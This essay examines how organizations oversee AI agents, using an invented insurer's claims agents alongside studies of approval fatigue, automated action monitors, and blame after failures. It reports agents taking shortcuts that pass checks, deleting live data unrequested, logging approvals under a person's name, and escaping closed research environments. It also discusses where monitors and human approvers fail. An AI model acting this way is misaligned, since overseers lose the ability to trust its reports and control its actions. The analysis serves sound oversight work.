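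Under the federated division of rights, the insurer's central function already approves agents that change shared records. It should also approve any change to a shared model and any agent that can instruct another unit's agents or has credentials that work outside its own unit.

The insurer may not know which of its agents affect other units. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults into a test version of the whole system. The insurer could put a false foreign address into a copy of its customer records, run the agents on the copy for a day, and see which units' results change. If a home policy disappears, the insurer has found a link between motor claims and household insurance before a customer loses her cover.

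## Whether frontline staff can oversee agents well

Even when an agent's mistakes affect only one unit, someone there has to notice them. The case for local oversight depends on frontline staff being best placed to do so. They know the work but may not know how AI agents fail, and recent experiments suggest that people approve agents' actions too readily even in their own field.

### Knowing the work and knowing the agent

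At the invented insurer, the handler who stopped the flood payments only needed to know that the policies exclude floods. Other faults are harder to spot with knowledge of insurance alone. Suppose an agent receives a 60-page builder's report, reads only the first 20 pages because of a software limit, and works out a reasonable-looking payment from those. The builder's note that the roof was rotten before the storm is on page 45, but a handler who has never heard of such limits has no reason to look there. An engineer would think of the limit but might not realize that a rotten roof changes the claim.

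Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, support the argument that knowing the work helps people oversee agents. Anthropic found that people with expertise in a task's subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, and that this expertise mattered, not programming skill. People mostly decided what to build and left the agent to decide how to build it.

Experts can give up decisions to an agent without meaning to. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have agreed with it no more than about half the time. Such questions often have more than one reasonable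 answer, so the analysts did not necessarily choose badly. But an organization that relied on staff like these to oversee an agent could not count their approval as an independent check.

### Agents in a biology laboratory

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a detailed study of these problems by Passi and Singh. They observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do ordinary laboratory work, and they interviewed people who build and use agents. They chose science because a result counts only if the researchers reached it by an acceptable method, which makes an agent's hidden shortcuts easier to recognize as failures.

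Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what an agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Products tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge people need to use them. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

One case shows why people have to audit an agent's steps as well as its results. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used data from only one fly. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

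That discovery depended on local knowledge, because an engineer who did not know the laboratory's rule about averaging could have read the same record and seen nothing wrong. It also took time. Passi and Singh cite another experiment, in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking a model to explain its steps doesn't solve the problem, since the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

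The lead researcher showed how a simple plot of a fly's left and right front legs could help him monitor agents during the work. A walking fly alternates these legs, so he can see within seconds if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn. However, the plot would still look right if an agent shifted every label by one video frame, which may happen when it moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The laboratory did not watch its agents continuously, so this example suggests what a useful signal might look like but does not test how well people monitor live agents.

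The insurer could chart each day's storm payments next to the weather record. A handler who saw large payments after a calm week would know that something was wrong. The handler would probably not have caught the flood payments this way, though, because floods often come with storms.

Passi and Singh call the third practice steering, which means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. The laboratory's staff disagreed about how much of the scientific method to put in those instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Detailed instructions also require the scientist to do much of the thinking in advance, and she can only warn the agent about failures she expects.

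The study covers one laboratory in depth and does not measure how many errors its staff caught or missed. Examining agents is those staff's job, and a claims unit would have less time for it and less experience of how agents fail.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. They may review plans more carefully because each plan is one substantial decision about work they understand, while permission requests are small, technical and frequent.

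To see whether people were reading approval requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

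In the earlier example of the storm claims agent, a handler confirmed every payment for three months. At 30 claims an hour, she would reach her fiftieth request in under two hours. If she tired as the testers did, she would then miss 19 out of 20 serious errors.

A real handler might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check.

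*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. But people seem to catch more threats when they expect danger, and players knew they were being tested. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work. Many players also caught threats by refusing too many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

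The two tests used different people and different commands, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that making errors less rare would be an easy remedy. The insurer could plant a wrong payment among the real requests every day or two, with the payment system set to block it even if the handler approves it. This would give her a reason to keep looking and measure how many errors she catches.

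Some users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Working with agents does not seem to make people careless in everything they do. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 software developers across 103 projects before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did the reviews of 228 developers on projects without agents. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The developers who worked with agents also tested their code somewhat more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes.

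### The high-reliability conditions in agent work

The Berkeley researchers tied the good record of aircraft carriers to well-understood technology, spare capacity, agreed goals and constant training. A unit that uses agents will struggle most to understand its technology, which changes faster than people can learn its faults.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon: the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. If the insurer keeps adopting new models, a handler who has spent a year learning what agents get wrong will have learned much of it from agents far weaker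 than the current ones.

Longer tasks also let more work pass between checks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent can therefore deliver more than three working days of skilled work at once, and at that length it fails about half the time. A reviewer with an hour could redo all of a one-hour task but has to take most of a 27-hour task on trust. People also step in less often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions when software approves its actions than under the previous default.

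Models do less well when a task requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Handlers' knowledge of their work is probably most valuable for decisions that take judgement, such as whether a ceiling fell because of a storm or years of neglect, rather than for tasks with a checkable answer, such as adding up a repair invoice.

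One of the main reasons for buying agents is to get the same work done with fewer people, which conflicts with keeping spare capacity. The National Academies' workshop record, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), includes the psychologist Cristina Banks's example of a call centre that automated its easy calls. Those calls had served as breaks, and without them staff faced a continuous run of difficult calls and their stress and anxiety rose.

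Managing agents also takes work. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites Anthropic's report on its own workforce. The share of the company's agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Neely cautions that one company's internal data are a weak basis for a general rule.

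Constant training is difficult because agents take over the work on which people used to practise. Neely recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the better automation becomes, the less practice its operators get for the moments that matter. Suppose a claims handler used to settle 20 claims a day and now sees only the one in 20 that the agent passes to her. She handles as many claims in a month as she once did in a day. These claims are unusual, so she may forget what an ordinary one looks like, and a new colleague may never learn. The insurer could have handlers settle some claims entirely without the agent, which would maintain their skills and provide human decisions to compare with the agent's.

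### Units judged by their output

Agreement on goals, the remaining condition, is hard to maintain if head office judges a unit by how many claims it settles. Suppose a weekly check of the household agent costs the unit 2,000 dollars a month in staff time and prevents 5,000 dollars in losses, so the company gains 3,000 dollars. If only 500 dollars of those losses would fall on this unit and the rest on others, the unit loses 1,500 dollars a month by doing the check. A unit head watching her own budget could drop it without being reckless.

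The benefits of checking less can also appear before the harm does. Anthropic reports that teams and enterprises using its automated approvals completed about 25% more code changes. More productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the feature, but a manager with a delivery target will notice the figure either way. The payroll company Gusto adopted the feature because fatigue from approval requests was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

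A unit can let its checks lapse while its records still appear to be in order. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes the financial startup Bashi AI, which required a second person to approve changes to its code. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, audited his own account for the period when this rule applied and found that a coding agent had submitted all 86 of its approvals of his engineers' changes. Of the 263 changes that needed approval, 71 had no other approval. The system logged each of the agent's submissions as Manji's, and he had kept no record of which ones he had decided himself. This was one small company, and convenience may explain the lapse as well as pressure to deliver. If the agent had used its own identity, as agents at the insurer do, the log would at least have shown who approved what.

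Giving units a safety target as well as an output target may not help. Banks warned the workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. Other speakers gave reasons staff stay silent even without such a reward. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their team and had to compromise on practices they thought important.

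The insurer could reduce the pressure by charging the household unit for losses its agents cause elsewhere, if it can trace those losses. It could also let someone outside the unit choose which of the agents' decisions to recheck, so the unit cannot pick the easy ones.

### What central reviewers can and cannot add

Central reviewers are less exposed to a unit's production targets, but they tire too, since they have to read the same long records. An agent's recommendation could also sway them as it swayed the analysts. And they know less about the task. In the laboratory, a reviewer who knew nothing about fruit flies would have seen a tidy file with an answer in the accepted range.

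Anthropic's experiment arguably resembles central review more than local oversight, because the testers were judging commands in an unfamiliar environment, as a head-office reviewer does with an agent from another department. Their 13.6% result is therefore not a reason to move approvals to the centre.

People working on their own projects let harm through as well. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those where software approved them. Users may choose different approval settings for different kinds of work, so the software may not account for the whole gap.

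The centre's main advantage is experience with agents. Its staff notice patterns across units, and they see many kinds of agent fail, so they can learn to recognize a skipped step or an unread page. At the insurer, they could give each unit a short list of the faults they have found in similar agents, and the handlers would decide what those faults would look like in a claim. For example, the centre might warn that agents sometimes read only part of a long document, and the handlers would know to test this with a builder's report that mentions rot near the end.

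### Software that checks each action

Automated monitoring can take over much of the routine approval work. In Anthropic's version, a second program examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

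| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the software alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through, so in this experiment they were a poor backup for it. The software does not seem to have reached 89% by blocking nearly everything, since only about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block.

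Software of this kind would spare both handlers and central reviewers hundreds of small decisions, but it could also make them less attentive to the decisions that remain. David Bates, a specialist in patient safety, told the National Academies' workshop that he feared people would oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate. If software stops 89% of dangerous actions, a handler who used to encounter one a month will encounter one about every nine months.

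Like the gateways described earlier, the check does not test whether permitted work is correct. The agent that used one fly to represent a group did nothing destructive, so the check would probably have allowed its actions. People who know the work could look for such errors in a sample of finished cases instead of approving each step. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

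The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that the software is better than asking people to approve every action, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also doubts that any such check could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking instructions to install a program that secretly steals data. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make the outcome depend less on whether a person or program catches a dangerous action.

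## Who answers when an agent causes harm

When people and software both fail to stop a harmful action, somebody has to explain it, compensate the person harmed and keep it from happening again. The company usually has to answer to outsiders. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility is harder to assign inside a company, because different people may have chosen the agent, approved it, set its limits and watched it.

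### Too many people to blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* that when many people contribute to an organization's decisions in different ways, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming one person is unfair if she could not have prevented the harm. Blaming only the organization treats all its members alike, whatever they did, and gives them little reason to act differently.

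Thompson thinks investigators can hold individuals responsible more often than they do. He asks whether a person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses the person. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if everyone involved used it, nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly may not know which of them will skip a safety check, but should expect that some will.

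Even when investigators have identified everyone's mistakes, the harm can be far greater than any of those people could fairly answer for. Thompson therefore wants organizations to appoint people to find and correct flaws in the organization's design. If a known flaw then causes a disaster, it will be clear who should have dealt with it. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, which can conflict because people often learn how an organization really works from friends inside it. Thompson admits that his remedy adds people when the problem is that too many are already involved, though each new person would have a precisely defined job.

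Federated oversight can easily let a unit and the central function blame each other when an agent causes harm. If an agent makes a wrong payment, the unit head can point out that the central function approved the agent, and the central function can reply that the unit chose and ran it, and both may be right.

### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it sometimes takes nearly all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology instead.

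One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. US news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

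In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped it, did not operate in self-driving mode. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

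These cases show that operators attract blame, but they don't show that the operators were blameless. The Uber driver had been looking down, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough knowledge and time at first to recover. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The operators had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the public heard of the accidents. Elish expects crumple zones to appear mainly in the first days after a well-publicized accident, when the operator's mistake is the easiest part to understand.

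At the insurer with 600 agents, the handler who confirms payments is the person most likely to be blamed for errors she has little control over. Her name is on every decision, but she handles 30 claims an hour, which leaves two minutes to check each one.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane had the job of directing both flights.

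In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident to practical drift, his term for the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. As in the earlier account by Shrivastava and colleagues, the danger comes when units that have each adapted the rules to their own work suddenly depend closely on each other.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes many such adaptations. No allied aircraft was supposed to enter the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exception because they went there so often, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Inside the zone, the helicopter crews kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside it. The controller for the approach to the zone should have handed the helicopters over to the controller for the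 zone. Controllers had stopped doing this, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers seemed a waste of effort, but that day the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

The Army and the Air Force had separate chains of command, and nobody below the senior commanders had authority over both. A reorganization had removed the post that coordinated them. The helicopter unit had sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The overall commander believed that all fighter pilots received the helicopters' schedule, because he flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had made a special effort to get it. The leader of the F-15 squadron had made no such effort.

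The radar crew later disagreed about who should have tracked unknown aircraft in the zone. Another officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack, but the fighter pilots did not report to him, though the rules required it. The official investigation quoted a commander who said this officer had no such authority. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the commander's statement was wrong.

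Official inquiries identified more than 130 mistakes. The military investigated 14 officers. Ten received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three received no punishment. Only the officer in charge of the controllers faced a court-martial. He argued that he was not responsible because his screen did not show the helicopters as friendly. His crew had removed their symbol after the radar signal faded. The court acquitted him.

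Snook calls the shooting a "normal accident in a highly reliable organization". He attributes the missed handover to a broken terminal that forced the two controllers to sit apart, but Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers normally skipped the handover even when they sat side by side. Ladkin (2025) calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*. Drift explains the missing safeguards better than it explains the decision to shoot. Officials of the operation told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and no reason to hurry.

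*Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who argue that departures from procedure are also common when nothing goes wrong and often help people cope with unusual conditions. A company that forbade all departures to prevent drift might therefore also prevent useful ones. The helicopters' exception might have been harmless if the fighter pilots had known about it. A unit at the insurer could therefore be free to change how its agent works, provided it records the change where units that rely on the agent's output will see it.

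### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a central authority relies on the organization it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets approved Boeing employees check on its behalf whether aircraft designs meet its rules, so it doesn't have to employ experts on every part of every aircraft. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work. Boeing still paid the people in the unit, and in a survey it ran in 2016, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

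The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Faulty readings set off MCAS before the two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed learned of this change only after the first crash.

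In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

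Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were defective. When held to account, Boeing could point to the FAA's approval, and the FAA could point to checks that Boeing had carried out. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors tried one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Some people blamed the pilots who died, although the captain of the first aircraft had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours.

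In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who may do this work at large manufacturers and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with the employees doing it. This should reduce the pressure, but the FAA still depends on manufacturers' employees for much of its knowledge. The insurer's central function depends on a unit in the same way whenever it approves an agent based on tests that the unit designed, ran and reported.

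### When everyone relies on the centre's signature

If a central overseer did all the checking, people elsewhere might stop checking. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, investors, banks and governments relied on a few rating agencies to judge how risky complicated securities were. A buyer who trusted a rating had little reason to study the mortgages behind the security. The agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest securities, although some of their own analysts knew the rating was undeserved. Rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, according to Thompson.

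A unit head at the insurer could treat central approval the same way. Suppose the head of the central function signs for the 240 agents that need central review. If each handles 30 items an hour for eight hours, she answers for 57,600 items a day. She can check that an agent has the right permissions and has passed its tests, but she cannot know whether it judged a particular ceiling correctly. If the company punishes her for every wrong payment anyway, she may protect herself by refusing useful agents or demanding more paperwork, neither of which makes the agents' decisions more accurate.

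The insurer could solve part of this problem by having each signature cover only what the signer has checked. The central function's engineer might confirm that the storm claims agent cannot pay more than 500 dollars or change an address. The senior handler might confirm that it judged 200 old claims correctly, including 20 that involved floods. This follows Thompson's advice to be as precise about what people are responsible for as about who is responsible. However, neither signature would cover how the agent affects other units, so somebody has to sign for that separately.

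### One owner, with enough authority

The simplest remedy is to name one person who answers for each agent. British financial regulation applies this idea to people instead of software. Since 2016 senior bank managers have had written statements of their responsibilities, and the same regime now covers insurers. Regulators can penalize a manager if her firm breaks the rules in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A named owner gives a customer or investigator someone to ask, and makes a unit less likely to forget that it has an agent running.

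Ownership works less well when two agents cause harm together, because each owner can show that her own agent did what it should. Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted one named person to approve an AI system and another to stop it, but they too were dealing with decisions about one system at a time. The insurer therefore needs owners not only for agents but also for shared things, such as the customer record and the rules for changing it.

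A person named as an agent's owner without power over it becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for harm she could not prevent. Before naming an owner, the insurer should ask whether she can see what the agent does, stop it and change its instructions, and whether she has time to do so. If any of these is missing, responsibility should pass to whoever controls it. For example, a manager who requires a handler to confirm 30 payments an hour should answer for errors that nobody could notice in the two minutes available for each payment. The handler would still answer for ignoring a warning on her screen.

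### Logs and protected reports

Investigators need records made at the time to find out who did what. The lead F-15 pilot forgot to turn on his video recorder, so investigators relied partly on the testimony of pilots who might face charges. Leveson and colleagues report that the pilots' explanations a week later differed significantly from those they gave immediately after the shooting. A useful log at the insurer would record which agent acted, which version of its instructions it was under, what information it used, and which person approved the action.

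A log can still mislead, as at the startup Bashi AI, where a coding agent's approvals appeared under the technical lead's name. Even an accurate log records only what happened, not which manager rejected a safer design a year earlier, so the company should also keep the reasons for approvals and refusals.

People know many things that logs don't record, but they may keep quiet if they expect punishment. In a 2018 survey of 7,887 British doctors, 55% worried about being unfairly blamed for errors caused by system failings, and 49% said they practised defensively. US aviation has long had a partial solution. Pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

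A missing report can cause harm even when nobody intended to hide anything. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the power to the motor that was forcing the nose down. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy, so the next crew did not learn of it.

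Reports also need someone with a duty to act on them. In October 1993, Army helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the shooting six months later. The insurer could assign every report an owner and a deadline, and tell the person who made it what happened next.

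Investigators can protect people who report and still find out who made each decision. Thompson criticizes the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assess individuals. Its report concluded, for example, that officials had not shared information, but without knowing which officials and why, nobody could tell which jobs needed to change. The insurer could investigate every decision fully and punish only people who were reckless, deliberately broke rules or hid what they had done.

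### Operators, risk staff and auditors

Many companies divide this work using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. Operating staff form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff form the second, which sets standards, gives advice and challenges the operators. Internal auditors, the third line, are independent of management, report to the board and check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. At the insurer, the units would be the first line and the central function the second.

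The insurer's central function also approves agents, controls their accounts and can switch them off. This is partly operating work, and the staff who do it cannot judge their own decisions independently, so the auditors have to examine the central function as well as the units. A related conflict arises if the central function must also encourage people to use agents. Thompson describes how one US agency both promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety, until the government split it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

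Extra lines can also recreate the problem of many hands. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. The radar aircraft over Iraq also had an extra line, in the form of experienced staff who were aboard to help the new crew with local procedures. During the flight, one of them was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area to read and sleep.

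Thompson warns that putting overseers above overseers leads to an endless series of them. Where possible, he prefers bodies at the same level with different tasks and a rule for settling conflicts between them. At the insurer, auditors could test whether the handlers' checks work instead of repeating them, for example by counting how many planted errors the handlers caught.

### What current rules require

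The EU's AI Act regulates both the companies that supply an AI system and its deployers, the organizations that use it in their work. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

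These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The list includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not ordinary household claims. An insurer in the EU could therefore run its storm claims agent without falling under Article 26, although data protection and insurance law would still apply.

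Article 26 requires capable overseers with real authority, which rules out some crumple zones. It expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and activities, so a company could put the overseers in a central office or in its units.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and covers agents directly, in any industry. It advises organizations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. It is more detailed about organizational structure than the EU's law, suggesting how to divide responsibilities among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and between the company and its suppliers. It also recommends linking each agent's identity to a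 responsible person or department. But it does not specify whether a company's centre or its units should have the power to approve or stop an agent.

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. Under the new, nonbinding guidance, banks should match their controls to each model's importance and have people with enough expertise and independence review it critically. Banks largely decide how to organize this work. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so banks have to rely on their general duties to manage risk from those systems. An American bank may therefore have more specific guidance for an old statistical credit model than for an agent that can move money.

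None of these rules settles the choice between central and federated oversight. A company that adopts either still has to show that particular people had the knowledge and power to do their jobs.

### A rejected claim for a burst pipe

In the earlier example, two agents each follow sensible rules, and a customer who spends three months in Spain loses her home cover. Suppose this happens in March, and the cancellation letter goes to her holiday flat, so she never sees it. In November a pipe bursts in her house and causes $18,000 of damage. The claims agent recommends rejection because she has no policy, and a handler confirms this in two minutes.

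The handler is the last person involved and the easiest to blame, but tracing the cancellation would have taken her 15 minutes and required motor records she has no permission to open. The table divides responsibility by what each person could have known and changed.

| Person | Contribution | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Head of household insurance | Let the agent cancel cover without asking the customer | The wrongful cancellation and the reply to the customer |
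| Head of motor claims | Let the agent enter temporary addresses in a shared field | Failing to tell other units what the field now contained |
| Head of the central function | Approved both agents without testing them together | The untested link between them |
| Manager of the claims handlers | Set the pace and denied access to motor records | A check that could not have found the error |
| Claims handler | Confirmed the rejection | Nothing, unless she ignored a visible warning |

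The customer should not have to wait while these people argue. The head of household insurance should restore the cover, pay the claim and explain the mistake, because her unit's agent took the action that harmed the customer. The company can decide later how much of the 18,000 dollars to charge to each budget.

The investigation depends on the logs, and eight months have passed since the cancellation. If the insurer had kept them only for the EU's six-month minimum, the entry that connects the two agents would be gone. The insurer should keep its logs for as long as a customer might take to discover the harm, which for an annual policy may be well over a year.

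The central function can use the entry to search for every policy that the household agent cancelled after another agent changed an address. If it finds 40 more, the insurer can reinstate them before another pipe bursts. The central function may also find an April report from a motor claims handler, warning that holiday addresses were ending up in the wrong field. The auditors should then ask who received her report and what that person did with it.

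## How AI developers oversee the agents they run themselves

Companies that develop AI models also run large numbers of agents in their own research and software development. The same people may train a model, test it and use it in their daily work, so they can miss the same flaw at every stage. An insurer, for example, buys a model that its supplier has already tested.

AI developers also run the newest models before anyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company's engineers used the models before release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. An unreleased model may be more capable than anything customers have used, and its safety training may be unfinished.

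Some of these projects are very large. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model at Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's first version of the proof, published two months earlier, had taken only dozens of agents. The insurer's 600 agents form 179,700 possible pairs, while 10,000 agents form almost 50 million.

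A research team at an AI developer is like a frontline unit at other companies. Its members know the experiment best and want to finish it quickly, often before a competitor does. They have the same reason to skip a slow check as a claims unit that head office judges by its output, but their agents are less familiar.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after its own agents got out of closed research environments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the most capable ("frontier") models from training to release. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that a model passes through three stages and that both the model and its safeguards need a safety review before each wider use.

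| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it | An environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees in their ordinary work | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations | Customers' data and tools | Training to behave as intended, filters and later investigation |

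The review between the first two stages would be the easiest to neglect, because no customer is waiting for the result and few outsiders would know if it was careless. It is important because a model in internal use can affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before internal use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also replays records of past work by its coding agent, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave.

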